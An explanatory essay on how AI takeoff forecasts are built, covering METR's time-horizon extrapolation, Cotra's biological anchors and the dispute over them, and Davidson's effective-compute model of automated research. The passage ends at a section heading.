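# How the choice of quantity to extrapolate divides AI takeoff forecasts

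## What a takeoff forecast is made of

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from partly automating human work to far exceeding human ability. Numerical forecasts of it have multiplied since 2020, and their dates have differed by decades. They address timing, which is when AI will reach some milestone, such as the ability to do all of a company's programming. They also address speed, which is how long AI will then take to get from that milestone to a much higher one. *AI Timelines*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this literature, uses "timelines" for the time until the milestone and "takeoff speeds" for the pace of progress after human-level AI.

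Takeoff speed is measured by the time between two milestones, so a forecast of speed contains two forecasts of timing. Forecasters choose different milestones. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) starts the clock when AI could easily take over a fifth of cognitive tasks and stops it when AI could take over the rest, whereas LessWrong's definition starts only at human-level AI.

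The two answers need not be correlated, though in some models they are. In Davidson's simulations, the easier advanced AI is to develop, the sooner it arrives and the faster takeoff runs. One reason is that companies could still put a much larger share of the world's chips into a single training run. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation built by a forecasting group, shows a similar correlation. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, is not sure the correlation is right, because if the milestone comes late, vast amounts of computing hardware will have accumulated by then and takeoff could be extremely fast.

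### The five pieces

The usual forecasting method, as Costa (2026) describes it in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, is to pick an indicator, estimate its rate of change, and solve for the date on which it crosses a threshold. In full, this method has five parts. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, published a simple forecast in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that includes the first four parts and leaves out the fifth.

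1. The extrapolated quantity is the measured series that the forecaster projects forward. METR used the time horizon: the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI completes with a stated success rate, in this case 50%.
2. The axis is whatever the forecaster plots the quantity against, usually calendar time or compute (the amount of computation that goes into building AI). METR used calendar time.
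3. The shape is the curve that the forecaster expects the quantity to follow. METR drew an exponential, with one doubling about every seven months.
4. The threshold is the value at which the forecaster says that a milestone has arrived. METR chose one month of human work, or 167 hours, partly because new employees start to earn their keep after roughly that long.
5. Feedback is any effect of AI on its own progress, for instance by writing the code that trains the next model. METR's extrapolation has none, though the paper notes that automated research would probably steepen the trend.

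A parameter is a number inside such a forecast, like the seven-month doubling time, that can change while the extrapolated quantity stays the same.

### Years to the threshold

When the doubling time is constant, one formula turns these pieces into a date:

years to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present value)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left before the threshold. In METR's data, OpenAI's model o1, released in December 2024, had a time horizon of about 39 minutes. The threshold of 167 hours is 257 times as long, or eight doublings away. At seven months per doubling, that takes 56 months, until August 2029. METR fitted its line to eleven models rather than starting from one, and its central estimate was mid-2029.

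Forecasters usually give a range of dates. METR's researchers recalculated their forecast 10,000 times, randomly resampling tasks and models and adding noise to the human completion times, and 80% of the resulting dates fell between mid-2028 and mid-2030. That range covers errors in measuring the past trend. It does not cover future changes in the trend or the chance that test results do not carry over to real work, which the researchers said were the source of most of their uncertainty. A narrow range may only mean that the forecaster held most of the five pieces fixed.

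Forecasters can reach different dates by estimating a parameter differently or by extrapolating a different quantity. Suppose one forecaster extrapolates a quantity that doubles every year and must rise 1,000-fold to reach a milestone. That is almost exactly ten doublings, so the milestone is ten years away. A second forecaster looks at the same series but estimates a doubling time of nine months, which gives 7.5 years. A third measures the same AI systems on a different scale, which also doubles every year but needs to rise only eightfold, so the milestone is three doublings, or three years, away.

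The example doesn't show which kind of change matters more in real forecasts, since a doubling time of 3.6 months on the first scale would also have given three years. It does show that changing the quantity moves the date only if the required rises on the two scales don't always occur together. If an eightfold rise on the second scale always went with a 1,000-fold rise on the first, the second scale would double only once every 3.3 years and both forecasts would be ten years. In the example both scales double yearly, so when the third forecaster declares the milestone reached, the first scale has risen only eightfold and the first forecaster thinks AI still has seven doublings to go. The two forecasters therefore disagree about how capable AI must be at the milestone, as well as about which scale to use.

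Forecasters can do some conversion between real measures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the results of many tests on one capability scale and maps that scale to time horizons. The best models had been gaining 0.55 units a year, which roughly corresponds to a time horizon that doubles every five months. If that trend continues to October 2028, the best models will score about 4.4 units, which corresponds to a time horizon of 17 weeks. The 95% interval for that time horizon runs from 2.6 to 30 weeks, a spread of three and a half doublings. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the capability score and still disagree by more than a year about when models will reach a given time horizon.

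### When the doubling time does not hold still

The formula requires exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), part of the research behind the AI 2027 scenario, models this by having each doubling of the time horizon take 10% less time than the last. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, and the third about 3.6. The infinite series of doublings adds up to 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite at that point.

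There is an argument for superexponential growth. If AI will one day beat humans at tasks of any length, its time horizon will then be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its own measure, calls the argument good but points out that it settles little. There is hardly any data on how strongly the curve will bend, and in the AI Futures Project's simulation, changing that one parameter can move the arrival of full coding automation anywhere from 2028 to 2050. Lifland gave exponential and superexponential growth a 45% chance each, and gave growth that slows down a 10% chance.

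The choice of axis can matter as much. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) kept METR's quantity but tied its growth to compute instead of the calendar. In its model, if compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute growth will slow from about 2028. Under those projections, the forecast date for AI completing one-month tasks with 50% success moves from 2029 to 2033, and the date for 80% success moves seven years later. A forecaster who plots against the calendar assumes, often without saying so, that compute will keep growing as it has.

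Using compute as an axis has a practical drawback, because it requires both a public estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon for the same AI system. Costa checked 62 systems and found only seven with both. Most of the closed models had no compute estimate, and METR had not measured any of the open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Feedback also changes the doubling time. Davidson guesses that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) as AI able to do a fifth of them. That is four powers of ten, so if effective compute grows about threefold a year, or half a power of ten, takeoff lasts eight years. This is the same formula, with powers of ten instead of doublings. A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks gives twelve years. When Davidson lets AI do part of the research and add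 to economic growth, takeoff shortens to five years.

Feedback and superexponential growth are easy to confuse because both bend a curve upwards. The AI Futures Project treats them separately, because long tasks might get easier for AI even if AI contributed nothing to research. A recent acceleration could come from either, or from neither. Kokotajlo thought the faster progress since 2024 more likely came from AI companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and that they could not keep expanding it at that rate.

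### Where quantity and parameter blur

A threshold is specific to the quantity being extrapolated. A threshold of 167 hours can't be applied to compute or revenue, so a forecaster who changes the quantity must also choose a new threshold, and the forecast date then depends on both choices.

Forecasters can also extrapolate the same quantity to different thresholds. Lifland and Jurkovic worked on the same forecast with the same measure, but their central guesses for the time horizon of a "superhuman coder" were 10 years and 1.5 months, which are 6.3 doublings apart. How much a difference in one parameter changes the forecast depends on the other parameters. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, this difference adds about 28 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it adds about eight, because the later doublings are much shorter.

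The shape of the curve can change what a threshold means. When Kokotajlo replaced the superexponential curve in his version of the AI Futures Model with an exponential one and changed nothing else, the forecast date for full coding automation moved five years later, to 2034. But he doubted that he should have kept everything else the same. On the natural reading of "time horizon", a model with a one-year horizon is better than a human at tasks much shorter than a year and worse at tasks much longer. On that reading, an exponential curve never produces a model that is better than humans at tasks of every length. Someone who expects such a model and still prefers the exponential has to interpret time horizon differently, which may require a different threshold.

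METR has also replaced its original set of tasks with a newer version. Costa compared seven systems measured on both and found that one doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new, though with so few systems the true figure could be anywhere from 1.02 to 1.39. Whether the two versions measure one quantity or two is partly a matter of taste. A workable convention is to count the threshold as part of the quantity when the measured series changes, and otherwise as a parameter.

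### The milestones

Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI that can do almost everything a human mind can. The term is too vague to put a date on, and the AI Futures Project largely dropped it in favour of narrower milestones. The table lists the most common milestones, along with the older idea of transformative AI.

| Milestone | What has to be true |
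|---|---|
| Transformative AI | AI changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. |
| Superhuman coder | With 5% of its compute, a company can run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. |
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. |
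| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would sooner rely on the AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | In almost every kind of cognitive work, AI equals or beats the top human experts. |
| Superintelligence | At virtually all cognitive tasks, AI is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional. |

An Automated Coder is a weaker milestone than a superhuman coder, which must also be fast and cheap. The wording of milestones also changes over time. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project compared the Superhuman AI Researcher with a company whose researchers were all as good as its best one. By November 2026, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised the group's dates, the group was comparing it with the best researchers in the world.

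Two forecasts can give different dates without contradicting each other, because they often predict different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, separates three stages: a capability exists somewhere, companies put it to wide use, and society measurably changes. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. The gap between stages can be long, as when American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains. Software spreads much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

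The wording of a question can change a forecast date more than most disputes about trends do. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. Forecasts also depend on conditions. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, so a forecaster who expects governments to step in could accept every number in their model and still give a later date. Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

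Takeoff forecasts differ in the quantity they extrapolate. The oldest kind projects training compute towards an estimate of what the human brain needs. Its successors project effective compute and assume that AI automates some of the research. Others extrapolate time horizons, or benchmark scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one number. Some forecasters use measures from inside AI companies, such as revenue or uplift (the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a group of workers). Growth models start from world output. Surveys and prediction markets pool people's judgement and need not extrapolate any quantity. One team may also use several quantities for the same milestone. Lifland and colleagues, for example, forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher using the share of research tasks that AI handles, AI's skill at choosing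 experiments, and uplift.

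## Training compute measured against the human brain

The best-known forecast based on training compute is by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when somebody could afford to train a "transformative model", meaning a single trained model that, once copied and put to work everywhere, would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she compared it to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, but general enough to be useful across the economy. She quantified the change as a tenfold increase in economic growth, from about 3% a year to about 30%.

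The forecast compares the compute needed to train such a model, which falls each year as algorithms improve, with the compute the best-funded project could afford, which rises each year. It extrapolates affordable compute over calendar time and uses the training requirement as the threshold. Unlike METR's threshold of 167 hours, this one changes over time. The forecast does not include feedback.

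### Why compute

Cotra needed something that she could measure and that seemed to drive progress. In a 2022 summary of her work, the research group Epoch AI gave several reasons for choosing compute. Compute has a standard unit, the FLOP (one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication), while data and algorithms have none. It also had a long record of growth. It had increased about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had improved 44-fold since 2012. Researchers had proposed many of the successful neural network designs decades before there was enough compute to make them competitive. Scaling experiments had also found that models improved predictably with more training compute.

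A graph of compute can show how much a company will be able to buy in 2040, but a forecast also needs an estimate of how much is enough to train transformative AI. Cotra based that estimate on the human brain, the one known example of general intelligence, and most of the uncertainty in her forecast comes from this step.

### From the brain to a training run

The human brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and twice a second. The number of FLOP needed to imitate one signal is uncertain, so plausible totals for the brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Cotra's median estimate was 10¹⁵.

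She guessed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. In a rough comparison of technologies with their natural counterparts, the artificial versions used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy. Her guess gave 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process what a person can process in one second. For a language model, this is the time it takes to process three or four words of text.

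That is the cost of running the model. Cotra estimated the cost of training it by multiplying three numbers:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × effective horizon length × number of data points

The number of data points needed to train a network depends on its size. Existing networks performed between 1 and 100 FLOP per adjustable connection each time they ran, and a model working at human speed would run between 0.1 and 10 times a second. Cotra used these ranges to derive a median of 3 × 10¹⁴ connections, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She estimated that the data needed grows in proportion to the number of connections raised to the power of 0.8, so a network twice as large needs about 74% more.

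The effective horizon length is how much experience a model must go through before anyone can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word and could be months for running a business. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. It differs from METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a finished model can complete.

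Her case for a long horizon rested on how efficiently people learn. GPT-3 had trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job involving language. A transformative model would probably have to pick up new skills about as quickly as people do. Evolution selected for that ability over generations that lasted months or years, so it might take months or years of experience to tell which of two models learns better.

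There were also reasons to expect a shorter horizon. Human trainers can immediately reward a step that they know will help later, as parents do with homework. Researchers can break long chains of reasoning into short steps and train a model on those. Some skills also carry over from short tasks to long ones. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota learned with a horizon of about two minutes, yet it beat human players at games that typically last twenty minutes.

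Cotra split the range of horizon lengths into three hypotheses. Short horizons run from one second to 17 minutes, medium ones from 17 minutes to 12 days, and long ones from 12 days to 32 years. With her other estimates at their central values, each second of horizon adds roughly 10³⁰ FLOP to the training run. The medium range has a median of 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds, so training would require about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. That is some 300 billion times the compute used to train AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing system whose training run was the most compute-intensive of 2019.

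### The six anchors

Cotra called each such comparison with biology an anchor. Besides the three based on neural networks, she considered three others.

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs between birth and age 32. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, that is 10²⁴ FLOP, only ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar. Cotra multiplied it by 1,000, partly because AI models were already training on far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. Much of the resulting range was still compute that companies could already afford, yet none had built a transformative model. She therefore ruled out anything below AlphaStar's level and discounted everything up to 10²⁷ FLOP. This raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP and removed about 30% of the anchor's probability.

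The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a tiny roundworm performing 10,000 FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this gives a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP.

For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the brain's processing power but gave the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. She counted it against this anchor that a model able to learn new video games as quickly as people do would have cost less than $3 million to train in 2020, yet researchers had been trying to make one without success. Her neural network formula put the cost at $200 million, which could explain why nobody had made one.

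| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median training compute with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation by one brain up to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain's processing power; feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's processing power; size of the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain's processing power; feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
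| Neural network, long horizon | Brain's processing power; feedback within months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Requirement exceeds every anchor | – | 10% |

Each weight is Cotra's judgement of the probability that the anchor describes the smallest sufficient amount of compute. She treated the long-horizon network as a cautious default and gave an 80% chance that it, or something that needed less compute, would work with 2020 methods, though she could see how someone might put this at a third. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that the combined distribution spans more than twenty powers of ten.

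### From compute to a year

The compute requirement falls over time as algorithms improve. Cotra's main evidence was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy had halved every 16 months. She expected slower progress towards a transformative model, because researchers could not optimise for it directly as they could for a well-defined test. Her halving times ranged from two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, and she capped the total gain at between 100-fold and 100,000-fold. Her estimate of algorithmic progress was far too slow, and the blogger Scott Alexander later identified it as her largest error (*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, 2026).

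Affordable compute is the budget multiplied by the FLOP each dollar buys. Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, with spending doubling every two years. She capped this spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, based on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. She expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, with that amount doubling every two and a half years.

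The medium-horizon anchor has the largest weight. Its requirement starts at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020 and halves every two years until it has fallen 1,000-fold. That takes ten halvings, so the requirement reaches 3 × 10³¹ FLOP in 2040 and stays there.

In 2025, $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By 2040 the budget has doubled seven and a half times, to about $180 billion, and each dollar buys 64 times as much compute. The project can then afford 4.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly a sixth of what it needs. Larger budgets and cheaper compute together double the amount it can afford about every 13 months, which would close the gap in 2043. But the budget reaches its ceiling of roughly $410 billion before then, which delays the date to about 2044. In Cotra's model the trends flatten gradually as they near their limits, so the model's date for this anchor would be somewhat later.

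The same arithmetic gives about 2036 for the short-horizon anchor and the early 2060s for the long-horizon one. The short-horizon requirement is about 3,000 times lower than the medium-horizon one, which moves the date eight years earlier. The long-horizon requirement is about 3,000 times higher, which moves the date almost twenty years later, because by then spending and algorithms have reached their limits and only cheaper hardware still helps much.

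For each year, the full model uses the whole distribution of requirements to calculate the probability that the requirement is no greater than the affordable amount. This probability reaches 10% in 2031, 50% in 2052 and about 78% in 2100. It could never exceed 90%, because Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if the requirement was greater than every anchor.

She also ran the model with cautious and aggressive inputs. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the resulting medians as 2090 and 2040, respectively. The chance of transformative AI by 2036 was 2% with the cautious inputs, 18% with her best guesses and 45% with the aggressive ones.

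### What happens in 2052

The year 2052 is the median estimate of when some project would be able and willing to pay for enough compute to train one transformative model. It doesn't estimate when the model would be finished, let alone when it would affect the economy.

Transformative AI could arrive later than the compute needed to train it. Developers might lack suitable data or training environments, or have trouble making the model reliable, and a government or a disaster might halt research. It could also arrive earlier, because a group of specialised systems, or a model that was superhuman in some fields and poor in others, might do the job more cheaply than one general model. Cotra guessed that these considerations roughly cancelled out at the median, and rounded her median date from 2052 to 2050. But she thought the model's probabilities for the next few years were probably too high,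 because there was little time to overcome unforeseen obstacles, and those for the distant future too low, because researchers would have had decades to find cheaper methods.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He wrote his objection as an imaginary dialogue that begins with a much older forecast. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from what was known about the retina that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second. He then used the trend in computing power to predict that supercomputers of that speed, and with them strong AI, would arrive by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but they did not bring strong AI.

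Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on the available computing power, people's knowledge of how to build minds, and the computing power a mind requires at each level of that knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing power. Knowledge is much harder to quantify, and he wrote that "we know almost nothing" about how much computing power a mind requires at each level. He illustrated the problem with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to date the end of the world without knowing the current minimum.

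Yudkowsky denied that a comparison with the brain could show how much computing power AI would need. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do an enormous amount of work in parallel that a chip could do in fewer operations, one after another. The brain also uses about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum energy for its computation. He therefore argued that engineers who understood intelligence well could build a mind with less computing power than a brain has, while engineers who understood it poorly might need vastly more.

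Cotra's model is more careful than Moravec's. She separated the compute needed to train a model from the compute needed to run it, allowed for better algorithms, and considered requirements from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. The range is so wide because no one yet knew the number that Yudkowsky called unknowable. She used her own judgement to weight the possibilities, and people who weighted them differently got different dates. Kokotajlo, for example, recalls putting his own numbers into her spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030.

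Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, defended the model in two essays. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he argued that most of Yudkowsky's critique targeted assumptions Cotra had not made. She had not claimed that transformative AI would be built in the way her calculation described, or that her compute estimates translated directly into a timeline. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with critics about most of the specific weaknesses they had raised but still found the method useful for bounding timelines.

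The argument for treating the date as an upper bound is that training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force way to build transformative AI. If that would work by a certain year, a cleverer method could only bring the date forward. Epoch AI calls the result a "soft upper bound". This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, since a bound does not require the brain to be efficient. But if 2052 is a rough upper bound, it can't be used to argue that transformative AI in 2030 is unlikely.

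Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did. He argued that if existing methods would not produce it until the 2050s, researchers would probably discover better ones first. He gave few dates, though *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's earlier review of the dispute, mentions a not entirely serious even-odds bet on 2030.

Alexander judged that the new paradigm had not appeared by 2026. Progress had come largely from more compute and more efficient algorithms, as Cotra had assumed. He also found that the strangest anchors, the highest and lowest, roughly cancel out, so keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. This record supports Cotra's view of how AI would improve, but also Yudkowsky's view that her date was too late. It is too early to tell which anchor was closest, because AI has not yet had the effect on growth that Cotra set as the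 milestone.

### Cotra's 2022 revision

Two years after finishing the report, Cotra moved her own median for transformative AI ten years earlier, to about 2040. She put the chance of its arriving by 2030 at 15%. She also raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%, and for 2050 to 60%.

Cotra's most important reason for shortening her forecast was a change in the milestone. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of the work in AI research would be enough. If human researchers needed ten years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made them ten times as productive would cut that to one year. A model that automates one field can be smaller than one that automates them all, and it has less need to learn unfamiliar skills quickly. That need had been her main reason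 for expecting long training horizons. Programming especially suits short horizons, because code is plentiful and a computer can test it immediately. She therefore put more weight on short horizons, including the possibility that scaling up language models to about the size of the brain would be enough.

She also corrected her estimate of compute prices, because a dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as much compute as she had assumed. In the medium-horizon example above, that correction alone would move the date about four years earlier. She now expected profitable AI products to attract more investment in chips and algorithms than her fixed trends allowed for. Finally, progress in deep learning had not stalled, and scores on several benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted.

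One finding pointed to a later date because Cotra's forecast relied on the brain comparison. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found with their Chinchilla model that developers could get better results from the same compute by training smaller networks on more data. Cotra had fixed the size of her network by reference to the brain, so the finding meant that it needed more data, and thus more compute, than she had thought. One reader objected that more efficient training should bring the date forward, which is true if the forecaster fixes the level of performance instead of the size of the network.

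### Why the model says little about speed

A forecast of speed needs two milestones, and Cotra's model has only one. It gives the probability that enough compute will be affordable by a given year, but has no threshold for AI that can do a fifth of human work or for AI far beyond human ability. The 21 years between its 10% and 50% dates measure Cotra's uncertainty about when a single event will happen, not the length of a transition. That gap would be the same whether the transition that followed took a month or thirty years.

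The rapid growth in Cotra's definition of transformative AI doesn't settle the matter either. It describes how fast the economy would grow once the AI model was in use, and she chose that number as the milestone. She did argue against the lifetime anchor partly because growth would have to jump from 3% to 30% without passing through the levels in between, whereas most technologies improve more continuously. But she used this argument to justify giving the anchor a low weight, and it wasn't a result of her forecasting model.

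AI progress doesn't affect the model's inputs either. Budgets, hardware prices and algorithms follow trends that Cotra set in advance, so an AI system that could do half of all AI research in 2040 would not improve the algorithms of 2041. Her 2022 argument about automated research depends on AI improving later algorithms, an effect she could include only by adjusting her forecast by hand. Davidson later built this effect into a successor model, along with a second milestone.

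## Effective compute and the automation of research

Davidson's model, which he built at Open Philanthropy, still extrapolates compute. It starts from Cotra's brain-based estimates of how much compute is needed to train transformative AI.

The model projects the effective compute of the largest training run, which is the product of three numbers:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

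Algorithmic efficiency is 1 for the algorithms of 2020. If researchers in a later year can get the same result with a tenth of the compute, each FLOP counts as ten. In this model, a tenfold increase in spending, FLOPs per dollar or algorithmic efficiency therefore has the same effect on what AI can do.

### The effective compute gap

The effective compute gap is the effective compute needed to train AI that can readily perform all cognitive tasks, divided by the amount needed to train AI that can readily perform 20% of them. Davidson weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020. A plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts as a cognitive task, but the purely physical part of the repair does not. AI can "readily" perform a task if using it would be profitable and organisations could adapt their work to it within a year.

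He called the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary. AI might reach 5% by automating a single activity such as driving, and at 50% it might already be transforming the world. A fifth of cognitive work is worth roughly $10 trillion a year, since about half of the world's $100 trillion output goes to workers.

Davidson's best guess for the gap was four powers of ten, but he thought anything from one to eight was plausible, with a ceiling of about nine. Nobody could measure the gap in 2023, when by his estimate AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, so he based his guess on indirect evidence.

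The ceiling comes from his estimates of the two thresholds. In the full version of his work, *Takeoff speeds report*, he put the requirement for full automation at 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, ten times Cotra's median for transformative AI. He judged that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about 300 times the largest as of mid-2022, would be too small to automate 20% of tasks. The thresholds are therefore at most nine orders of magnitude apart.

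Comparisons between brains suggest that the gap in training compute between partial and full automation is small. Among people, a 10% larger brain goes with about 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase in size is about 24 compounded increases of 10%, or about 110 points, which is enough to go from an IQ of 45 to one of 155. A model ten times larger also needs about ten times more data, so training it takes about 100 times more compute. The gap may also be small because the tasks in most jobs depend on each other, which makes it hard to automate only some of them. AI that can usefully take over a fifth of these tasks may therefore not be far from taking over the rest.

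Comparisons between tasks suggest a larger gap. In the extrapolated language model scores that Davidson examined, the hardest benchmarks needed four to five orders of magnitude more compute than the easiest, and he expected jobs to vary more than benchmarks do. The gap could be wider still if tasks differ in what Cotra calls effective horizon length, the amount of experience needed per data point. If ten seconds is enough to train AI for the first 20% of tasks but the last ones need a month, that difference alone would raise the compute requirement by about five orders of magnitude.

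The two groups of evidence conflict because the comparisons between brains treat intelligence as a single scale, while AI's abilities are much more uneven. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers faster than anyone, but it can't do the rest of an accountant's job. The more uneven AI's abilities remain, the longer it will take to get from automating the first fifth of tasks to automating the last.

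### How the feedback works

The model first converts effective compute into a share of tasks. Davidson's code fixes a few points and interpolates between them on a logarithmic scale. With his best guesses, the points include these:

| Effective compute of the largest training run (FLOP with 2020 algorithms) | Share of cognitive tasks AI can perform |
|---|---|
| 4 × 10³⁰ | 5% |
| 10³² | 20% |
| 5 × 10³³ | 50% |
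| 10³⁶ | 100% |

The model then calculates how much this automation adds to research. If AI does a share *x* of the tasks, the short-term boost lies between two values:

smallest boost = 1 ÷ (1 − *x*)

largest boost = 1 ÷ (1 − *x*)³

If AI does half the tasks, people can move to the other half, so twice as many work on each remaining task and output doubles. AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did, which could raise output up to another fourfold. Even unlimited AI workers can't raise it further, because the tasks people still do limit total output. The maximum boost is therefore eightfold, or 2 cubed, and the exponent of 3 reflects Davidson's guess about how severe this bottleneck is. At 20% automation the boost is between 1.25 and about 2 times, and at 75% it is between 4 and 64 times.

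Research then improves chips and algorithms, with diminishing returns:

doublings of efficiency = *r* × doublings of cumulative research

Davidson fitted *r* to past spending and progress, and got about 5 for hardware and 1.25 for algorithms. At 1.25, cumulative research has to grow by 74% for each doubling of algorithmic efficiency. A field that does the same amount of research every year adds a shrinking percentage to its total, so its progress slows. Research has to grow exponentially to keep efficiency doubling at a steady pace. Davidson expected human effort alone to increase cumulative research on algorithms by about 25% a year, which would double their efficiency every 2.2 years.

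Investment is the other part of the loop. Davidson assumed that investors and governments would "wake up" once AI could automate about 6% of tasks. In the model, world spending on AI chips then doubles every three years, and the largest training run's share of those chips roughly triples each year until it reaches about a tenth. Automation also raises world output, which makes more money available for training runs. The larger runs automate more tasks, which raises output further.

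Physical limits slow the loop. Davidson guessed that unlimited AI workers without any new equipment would raise world output only about sixfold, and progress in hardware research about 100-fold. Research on algorithms needs compute for experiments, and that compute can also run short.

### Crossing four powers of ten

In a simplified case without feedback from automated research, effective compute that grows tenfold every two years takes eight years to close a 10,000-fold gap.

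Now suppose that growth speeds up as AI takes over tasks. A footnote in the version of the report on Open Philanthropy's site describes a model in which the speed is inversely proportional to the share of tasks that people still do. At 20% automation, growth is 1.25 times its original speed, and at 60% it is 2.5 times. If each power of ten automates another 20% of tasks, the four steps take the following times:

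| Tasks automated | Years at constant growth | Years with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 2 | 1.4 |
| 40% to 60% | 2 | 1.0 |
| 60% to 80% | 2 | 0.6 |
| 80% to 100% | 2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 8 | 3.2 |

The feedback makes takeoff 2.5 times as fast, and more than a third of the time saved comes from the last step, which takes about ten weeks. This case leaves out diminishing returns and most bottlenecks, but the ratio is almost the same in Davidson's full simulation, where takeoff fell from twelve years to five.

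In the simplified case, the length of takeoff is proportional to the gap. A gap of one power of ten takes two years at constant growth and about ten months with feedback. A gap of eight powers of ten takes 16 years at constant growth and 6.4 years with feedback.

Small gaps close even faster in Davidson's estimates, because a company can cover the first tenfold increase or so by using a larger share of the world's chips. He describes how one big buyer could make the largest training run 100 times bigger by buying most of a leading chip company's output for a year. With a 100-fold gap, takeoff would last only two to three years even if AI never helped with research.

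The growth rate of effective compute is uncertain, as is the size of the gap. An undated set of slides on the same framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, gives a fast scenario of six months and a slow one of 16 years. In the fast scenario, the gap is one power of ten and effective compute grows by two powers of ten a year, while in the slow one the gap is eight powers of ten and growth is half a power a year. The 32-fold difference in takeoff time is the product of an eightfold difference in the gap and a fourfold difference in growth. Both scenarios extrapolate effective compute between the same two milestones, so the choice of quantity doesn't explain the difference.

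### The three-year median

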